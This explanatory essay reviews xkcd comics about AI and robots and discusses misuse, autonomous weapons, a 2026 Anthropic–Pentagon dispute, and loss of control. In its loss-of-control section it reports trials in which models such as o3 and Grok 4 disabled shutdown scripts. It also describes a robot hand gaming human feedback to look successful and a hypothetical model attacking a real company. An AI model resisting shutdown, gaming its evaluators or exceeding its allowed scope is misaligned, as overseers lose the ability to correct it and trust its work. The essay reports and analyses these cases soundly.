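A rule can also protect against the person giving the orders. *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) compared a model's choices in science-fiction dilemmas with the choices people wanted a machine to make. The model agreed with people 79.4% of the time, and 95.8% when it also had a written list of principles. Under an adversarial prompt, agreement fell to 23.3% without the principles but only to 92.3% with them. That's encouraging for anyone worried about Munroe's third ordering, although picking a good answer from a list is easier than behaving well, and the human-labeled test had only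 51 questions.

### "Judgment Day", "Singularity" and "Robots"

In "Judgment Day" (#1626, January 2016), the computers controlling the world's nuclear weapons become sentient and are horrified. They ask, "Oh my god, why do you even have all these?" and launch the missiles into the sun. In the title text, this took a lot of booster rockets, which Amazon had luckily built for same-day delivery to the Moon. People lose control of their weapons, and the world gets safer. The joke works because the computers have better values than we do, but becoming sentient wouldn't guarantee that.

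"Singularity" (#1668, April 2016) is about the technological singularity, a predicted point at which AI improves itself beyond human understanding. Cueball's laptop announces that it has arrived, says "So long, suckers!" and flies away before he can print his file. His phone stays behind because it "was not a true believer", and says that the two of them must now face the tribulation. Cueball goes to look for a book. explain xkcd's *1668* identifies this as a parody of the Rapture, in which some Christians expect God to lift believers into heaven. Munroe compared beliefs about AI to religion two years before Singler's article on the basilisk, but the strip only pokes fun at the expectation and gives no reason to think it's false.

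"Robots" (#1955, February 14, 2018) came out the day after Boston Dynamics posted a video of a four-legged robot opening a door for another one. The video had over four million views within a day, according to explain xkcd's *1955*. It undercut Munroe's argument in "Robot Apocalypse", where doors stop most of the machines. In the new comic, Cueball says that we're all going to die. Megan replies that humans see a robot open a door and assume they're in mortal peril, so it makes more sense to say that the robots are all going to die. In the title text of *Robots*, Munroe drops the irony and advises readers to "be nervous about the people with the resources to build them".

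### The timeline in "Robot Future"

A month later, Munroe expanded that title text into a strip. xkcd's *Robot Future* (2018), #1968, published on March 16, is a timeline with no characters. It starts at "Now", then marks when AI becomes advanced enough to control "unstoppable swarms of killer robots" and when it "becomes self-aware and rebels against human control", followed by three question marks. A bracket labeled "The part I'm worried about" covers the stretch between the swarms and the rebellion. Another, labeled "The part lots of people seem to worry about", covers everything after the rebellion.

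In the title text, Munroe says that we already live in a world of flying robots killing people, as he had in "More Accurate" nine years earlier. He worries "about who the machines give power to" rather than how powerful the machines are. explain xkcd's *1968* takes this to mean that the machines will take over and then put some humans in charge. The simpler reading is that the machines give power to the people who own them. It is also the only reading that fits the bracket, which ends before any machine takes over.

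The strip argues that misuse will come before loss of control and deserves more of our worry. It doesn't say why obedient swarms would be so much worse than existing armies, but a good reason is that a ruler who wants to turn an army on the public needs thousands of people to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. Refusals don't always help. In "Robot Apocalypse", Munroe expected some officers to ignore a launch order but others to carry it out. A swarm that always obeys removes even the chance of refusal, so a small group can do what used to take the cooperation of a large one.

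### Has misuse come first?

TWIML AI's *Boston Dynamics*, a commentary from a machine-learning podcast, agrees with Munroe about which danger comes first. It calls a robot killing on a person's orders the most likely near-term scenario, and warns that autonomy multiplies the damage and distances people from the killing.

The campaign film *Slaughterbots*, which explain xkcd recommends alongside the strip, turns this fear into a story. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, released it in November 2017 to argue for a ban on autonomous weapons. An executive shows an applauding audience a palm-sized drone that recognizes a face and fires an explosive charge into the skull. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones to murder politicians and student activists, and the drones never malfunction or rebel. The film makes a good case that such a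 weapon is technically plausible, but a weaker case that such a massacre is likely. The defense analyst Paul Scharre objected at the time that it assumes nobody would develop defenses.

Real weapons have become more like the film's. A United Nations panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, though it didn't establish that any had killed someone that way. In the war in Ukraine, both sides have used drones that can fly the last stretch to a target after jamming cuts off the pilot. People still choose the targets in most known cases, and nets, guns and jammers stop many of the drones. "Unstoppable swarms" don't exist yet. But armed drones under human command have killed a great many people, and no self-aware AI has rebelled, so events have so far followed Munroe's order on that point.

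The 2026 dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon is even closer to the strip's concern, because it was about who gets to set the limits. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute, drawing on the court's opinion. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth directed the department to require "any lawful use" terms from AI companies. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and it refused. On March 3 he declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the department ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

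A federal appeals court upheld that decision on September 25 by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a national-security risk. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

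The dispute shows that a government was willing to punish a supplier for keeping a veto over two of the uses that people like Munroe fear most, though it doesn't prove that the Pentagon planned to use Claude in either of those ways. The government's position isn't absurd, because nobody elected Anthropic, and a company that can decide what an army may do with its software also has a lot of power. Both sides include the "people with the resources to build them" whom Munroe warns about in the title text of "Robots".

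### Loss of control without a rebellion

The timeline's weak point is its third mark, where people lose control only once an AI becomes self-aware and rebels, as in the films. Researchers who worry about losing control mostly mean that a capable system pursues the goal it has, or the task somebody gave it, in a way nobody wanted, and people fail to stop it in time. The system doesn't need to be conscious or resent anyone. Munroe had already made this point in "Genetic Algorithms", where one wrong setting produces Skynet.

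Such a system might also resist being switched off, even without a rule telling it to protect itself, because it can't finish its task if it isn't running. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) describes trials in which OpenAI's o3 model disabled or rewrote a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, that fell to 7 of 100. Claude and Gemini models almost always complied, while Grok 4 interfered about 90% of the time despite a strong instruction. These scenarios were artificial. The drop from 79 to 7 suggests that o3 was mostly putting its task ahead of a shutdown it hadn't been told to accept, which is less sinister than a will to live but would create the same problem for a person trying to turn the machine off.

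Loss of control could begin with an ordinary mistake. Suppose testers ask a model to break into a simulated company's computers, but someone has accidentally left the model connected to the internet. The model ignores signs that its target is real and carries on, hiding nothing from the testers. This would be a small loss of control, partly caused by human carelessness. It wouldn't be misuse, because nobody ordered an attack on a real company, or rebellion, because the model is still trying to do what the testers asked. It could happen well before the third mark on Munroe's timeline.

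The two dangers can also occur together. The people most eager to misuse such machines are likely to be the least careful with them, and if a swarm is unstoppable, even its owner can't stop it. A general who orders it to destroy the enemy's forces has to trust that it will identify them correctly and recognize a surrender, and rushing to deploy it before a rival does leaves less time to check.

Even if misuse comes first, it doesn't necessarily deserve more worry. That depends on how bad and how likely each danger is, and how long it takes to prepare for. Loss of control to a superintelligence could be permanent, and preventing it may take years of research that has to start early. The rule of a dictator whose army never disobeys might also be permanent, so permanence doesn't clearly make either danger the greater worry. Munroe is right that the films shouldn't distract people from whoever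 owns the drones, but the strip gives no good reason to leave loss of control for later.

The hardest problem is that the remedies conflict. The obvious protection against the killbot hellscape is a machine that refuses bad orders, but it will sometimes refuse good ones, or refuse to be corrected. Somebody therefore has to be able to overrule it, and that person then has the control over machines that worries Munroe.

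## Machine learning and chatbots in the comic, 2014 to 2026

"Robot Future" is about killer swarms that nobody had built. In other strips from those years, Munroe drew AI that programmers were already using. The problems in these strips are smaller and mostly come from software that can't do something simple or gives wrong answers that nobody can explain.

### A bird in five years

In *Tasks* (xkcd #1425, September 24, 2014), Cueball asks a programmer for an app that checks whether a user's photo was taken in a national park. The programmer, whom fans call Ponytail, says that's an easy lookup and asks for a few hours. When Cueball also wants the app to check whether the photo is of a bird, she says, "I'll need a research team and five years." According to the caption, it can be hard for programmers to explain the difference between an easy job and a "virtually impossible" one.

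Checking whether a photo was taken in a park is easy because the phone records its location, and the program only has to compare the coordinates with a map. Recognizing a bird is harder because it appears as a pattern in millions of pixels that changes with the species, pose, light and background, and nobody has written rules that cover every case. In the title text, Munroe recalls that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky gave a couple of undergraduates the same sort of problem as a summer project in the 1960s, and adds, "Half a century later, we're still working on it."

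Researchers were closer to recognizing birds in photos than "Tasks" suggests. In 2009 they had released ImageNet, a collection of millions of labeled photos, so that programs could learn from examples instead of rules. In 2012 a neural network trained on ImageNet failed to find the right label within five guesses for 15% of test images, compared with 26% for the runner-up. Less than a month after "Tasks", the photo site Flickr launched a page called Park or Bird that answered both of Cueball's questions. By the following summer, a tool from Cornell University could identify several hundred North American bird species.

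Ponytail's estimate was about right for the research, but other people had already done most of that work. The explain xkcd page on *1425* now calls bird detection "a relatively easy application of existing technologies".

On the strip's tenth anniversary in September 2024, the programmer Simon Willison called it amazing that recognising a bird had gone "from PhD-level to trivially easy". He thought the caption still held, and that language models, which are trained to predict text, had made the problem worse. Because these computer systems were bad at maths and couldn't reliably look up facts, he said, programmers could no longer trust their instincts about what is easy. He added that many more people were writing software with AI's help and meeting the problem for the first time.

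Willison's example was a user who couldn't get a Claude Artifact to analyze images. Artifacts are small apps that Anthropic's Claude writes and runs in the browser. Claude itself could analyze images, but a security setting stopped the app from sending anything to a language model. Anthropic lifted that restriction in June 2025, and the remark about maths is also out of date, but Willison's general point still holds. The obstacle was unrelated to the model's ability, and the user had no way to guess that.

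### Stirring the pile

By 2017 programs that learn from examples were widely used, and Munroe turned to how they work. In *Machine Learning* (#1838, May 17, 2017), a man with a paddle stands on a heap that has a funnel marked "data" at one end and a box marked "answers" at the other. He tells a visitor that you pour the data into "this big pile of linear algebra" and collect the answers on the other side. When the visitor asks what happens if the answers are wrong, he replies, "Just stir the pile until they start looking right."

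Linear algebra is the mathematics of lists and grids of numbers. *Geometry and Linear Algebraic Operations*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, calls it "one of the key mathematical pillars" of machine learning. A neural network turns a photo into a list of numbers, multiplies the list by a grid of adjustable numbers called weights, and passes the result to the next layer, which has its own weights. In the final output, one number might stand for "bird". The joke is right that nobody chooses the weights by hand, and right to suggest that the man on the pile couldn't tell you what any one of them is for.

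A reader on explain xkcd's page for *1838* corrected the comic's description, noting that a pile of linear algebra alone wouldn't work. Multiplying by one grid of numbers and then another gives the same result as multiplying once by a third, so a hundred layers could do no more than one. Networks therefore apply a simple nonlinear function between layers, such as replacing every negative number with zero.

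Stirring is the bigger distortion. freeCodeCamp's *How Machine Learning Leverages Linear Algebra to Optimize Model Training* defines training as finding a function's best parameters from data, and the usual method has a definite direction:

1. Run the network on some examples and measure how wrong its answers are with a single number, the error.
2. Calculate for every weight whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the error, and how steeply.
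3. Change each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error: new weight = old weight − step size × slope.
4. Repeat with more examples, many thousands of times.

If a weight is 0.50, the slope is 2 and the step size is 0.01, the new weight is 0.48. Changing millions of weights at random would almost never help, because most combinations of changes make things worse. Real training does involve some chance, since the weights start at random values and the examples arrive in shuffled order. Engineers also use some trial and error when they try different step sizes and numbers of layers. But the comic's image of stirring with a paddle leaves out the calculation in step 2, which is what makes training work.

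The strip also doesn't show the man testing the system. A network can memorize its examples and fail on everything else, so engineers hold some data back and check its answers on that. If the man only watches the box until he likes what comes out, he won't find out whether it has just memorized its examples.

The words "looking right" have become more apt since 2017. One reader at explain xkcd imagined managers training a system to choose whom to promote. If they correct it whenever it disagrees with them, it learns their prejudices, and its output later becomes the reason a candidate loses out. The example seems quite relevant, because the answers only have to look right to the managers, as they do to the person holding the paddle in the comic. Another reader thought it had nothing to do with the comic.

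A month after the strip, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method of training AI on human judgments of which of two attempts looks better. In one experiment, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. This is the problem from "Genetic Algorithms" again, with people's approval in place of a written formula, and it gets worse as the work becomes harder for people to check. Companies later used the same basic method to turn language models into chatbots.

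In the title text, the pile gets soaked with data and turns mushy over time, "so it's technically recurrent". A recurrent network feeds its earlier results back in, so what it has already read affects how it handles the next word. The pun was well timed, because in June 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a design that doesn't use recurrence and is now the basis of ChatGPT and most other language models.

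Some people have used the strip to explain failures it doesn't fit. The AI critic Gary Marcus reposted it in February 2024, when ChatGPT spent several hours answering in gibberish. OpenAI traced the gibberish to a bug in the software that ran the model, which made it pick slightly wrong words. The model itself, which the strip draws as a pile, was fine.

### The people around the machine

Other strips from this period are about the work that AI leaves to humans. "Self Driving" (#1897, October 2017) shows a website's sign-up form that asks whether a picture contains a stop sign, and tells the user to hurry because the company's car is almost at the intersection. Websites did use such puzzles to keep out bots and label images, but not to guide cars in real time.

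In "Machine Learning Captcha" (#2228, November 2019), users must prove they are human by clicking on the places where they would hide in a robot uprising. In the title text, Munroe thinks they will more likely have to pick out people who look disloyal to a company or government. This applies the worry from "Robot Future" to a technology that already existed, since recognizing faces in photos is much the same problem as recognizing birds.

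A strip from August 2020 makes fun of programmers who expect scientists to beg for their "magical machine minds". The scientists instead want help getting graphs into Excel from Polaroid photos, which they took through a window because wasps had infested the lab. *Fogknife*, a blog whose writer had worked with biologists as a "know-it-all coder", used the strip as an illustration in 2021, and the writer returned to it in *Revisiting Toombs* (2026). The strip was fair about the programmers' manners, but scientists did need machine learning. Four months after the strip, DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of proteins from their chemical sequences about as well as many laboratory methods. Chatbots can now also read graphs from photos like the ones in the strip.

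### "Superintelligent AIs"

Munroe returned to imagined machines in *Superintelligent AIs* (#2635, June 20, 2022). Three AIs, drawn as small white lumps, float above Cueball and Megan, all talking at once. One is explaining what Turing really intended by his test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. Another begins, "But suppose the AI in the the box told the human that..." The third has a version of the trolley problem with three tracks. (In the usual version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you divert it to a track where it will kill one.) According to the caption, this should have surprised nobody, since AI researchers created the AIs.

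The AI discussing the box is plainly not in one and could do anything, but it prefers to have the discussion. Munroe has described a similar distraction in himself. He told the Union of Concerned Scientists (2024) in a podcast interview that it's easy to trap people like him with a riddle that seems solvable, and that an interesting puzzle can derail him for a day. In TED's *Randall Munroe answers your wildest questions* (2022), recorded for a podcast four months after the strip, he contrasted questions that have answers with "stuff you can argue about forever", which is what the three AIs have chosen.

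explain xkcd's *2635* suggests that the news may have inspired the strip. On June 11, The Washington Post had reported that the Google engineer Blake Lemoine believed LaMDA, the company's unreleased chatbot, to be sentient. The timing fits, but none of the three AIs says anything about its own feelings, so this is only a guess. Readers there argued about LaMDA anyway, and one linked to an article showing that such a chatbot changes its answers with the wording of the question, which counts against a consistent mind behind them.

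Someone also gave the AIs' unfinished sentences to a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. It completed the sentence about the box with "there was no AI in the box", and in the one about the trolley it put an AI on one of the tracks.

The idea that AIs would take after the people who made them has held up fairly well. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that when two copies of its model Claude Opus 4 talked to each other with no task, they nearly always turned to the nature of consciousness. In an earlier chat between two copies of Cleverbot, one had claimed to be a unicorn. But language models learn from the writing of millions of people, most of whom have never worked on AI, and then from further training that the company chooses. They can pick up harmful traits from either.

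The title text reverses a line from the film *Jurassic Park*, in which a mathematician complains that the scientists who brought back dinosaurs were so preoccupied with whether they could that they never asked whether they should. Munroe's scientists were preoccupied with whether they should, and "didn't stop to think if they could". According to explain xkcd, this mocks people who spent too long on the ethics of AI instead of trying to build it.

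That was a reasonable tease in June 2022, even if the drawing contains three superintelligences, which the researchers evidently could build. LessWrong had been discussing such machines for 13 years, and the best chatbots still lost track of a conversation. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30 (Languagehat's *Linguist vs Chatbots* places a December 4 tweet four days after the release). By late 2026, models could do long programming jobs on their own and prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. They fell short of being superintelligent at almost everything, but the question of whether researchers could build such machines was no longer funny, and the people who had started early on whether they should had less time than the joke suggests.

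Munroe was more accurate about what they chose to discuss. Whether an AI could talk a guard into opening its box mattered less than expected, because companies opened the box themselves. OpenAI began connecting ChatGPT to the web in March 2023, less than four months after its release, because that made it more useful. Black Hat's "Cool. Let's open it" was a better forecast than Cueball's explanation. The arguments assumed that the guard would want to keep the box shut, but they weren't wasted, since a more capable model might still have to be contained.

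### After ChatGPT

"Disclaimer" (#3126, August 2025) is about widely used chatbots. In the title text, someone has claimed that no human would answer a forum thread about Tom Bombadil, a minor character in *The Lord of the Rings*, by writing and editing hundreds of words with "fancy punctuation, and two separate uses of the word 'delve'". The speaker replies, "Unfortunately for both of us, you are wrong." The use of "delve" in scientific abstracts had risen sharply after ChatGPT's release, and many people treated the word as proof that a machine had written the text.

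In early 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a Turing test with five-minute conversations, which Megan had thought beyond computers in 2011. Judges who talked to both a person and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to play a particular character, picked the model as the human 73% of the time. The speaker in "Disclaimer", by contrast, is a human who fails to pass as one.

Suppose chatbots write 100 of every 1,000 posts on a forum, and 80 of those are long and carefully formatted. If only 5% of the 900 human posts look like that, they add another 45, and a reader who denounces every such post as a chatbot's will be wrong 36% of the time. More people probably write that way on a forum for Tolkien fans, so the error rate there would be higher.

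Readers recognized themselves in the comic. In a discussion titled *xkcd #3126* on the forum network Lemmy, one reader had heard that semicolons were now a sign of AI. Another, proud of knowing when to use a dash, wrote "I no longer feel special; it feels wrong." A third hoped that imperfect English would prove they were human, but it may not. Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford found in 2023 that automatic detectors wrongly flagged as AI-written more than half of a set of English essays by non-native speakers, partly because the essays' vocabulary was more predictable.

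Neither "Superintelligent AIs" nor "Disclaimer" is about catastrophe. Nobody controls the AIs in the first comic, but they do no harm, and the damage in the second is to trust between people.

Munroe didn't turn xkcd into a comic about chatbots. He published about 170 strips from September 18, 2023 to October 18, 2024, and none of their titles names AI or a chatbot, though a strip can deal with AI without naming it in the title, as "Disclaimer" does. One strip from those months, "Goodhart's Law" (February 2024), bears on AI risk without mentioning AI. In it, one character explains that a metric stops being a good metric once it becomes a target, and a colleague proposes a bonus for anyone who identifies a metric that has become a target. AI researchers use the same law to describe systems like the robot hand, which raise their score without doing the job.

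Tyler Vigen, who collects absurd correlations, tried to count xkcd's AI strips by year. He extracted the text of every strip with software and had a language model decide which ones were about AI. The resulting series, *xkcd comics published about artificial intelligence*, correlates at 0.93 with air quality in Elmira, New York, over six years. His longest comparisons cover 16 years, so the count probably ends around the time of ChatGPT's release, too early to show whether Munroe drew more AI strips afterwards. A model given only the text could also miss "Tasks", which never mentions AI.

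### Munroe in interviews

Munroe's interviews add little on AI. In his 2022 conversation with TED, only the host brought it up, as an example of the big questions the show usually covers. Munroe talked about geysers, paint and a phone made of vacuum tubes.

In November 2024, two years into the chatbot boom, the host of the Union of Concerned Scientists' podcast asked Munroe what he was concerned about. He named the unimaginable scale of time and space, and then climate change, which he said he spends a lot of time worrying about. He never mentioned AI. It evidently wasn't the first danger that came to mind, though one answer to a group known for its work on climate doesn't show that he had stopped worrying about killer robots.

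He also said that people dislike being lectured, so when he raises a concern in the comic, he prefers to "show people things that make me concerned" and let them decide how they feel. His example was a chart of the earth's temperature in which readers scroll through thousands of years before the line bends sharply at the end. "Robot Future" is also a timeline, but it has no dates or measurements, so it gives readers who don't already share the worry nothing to check.
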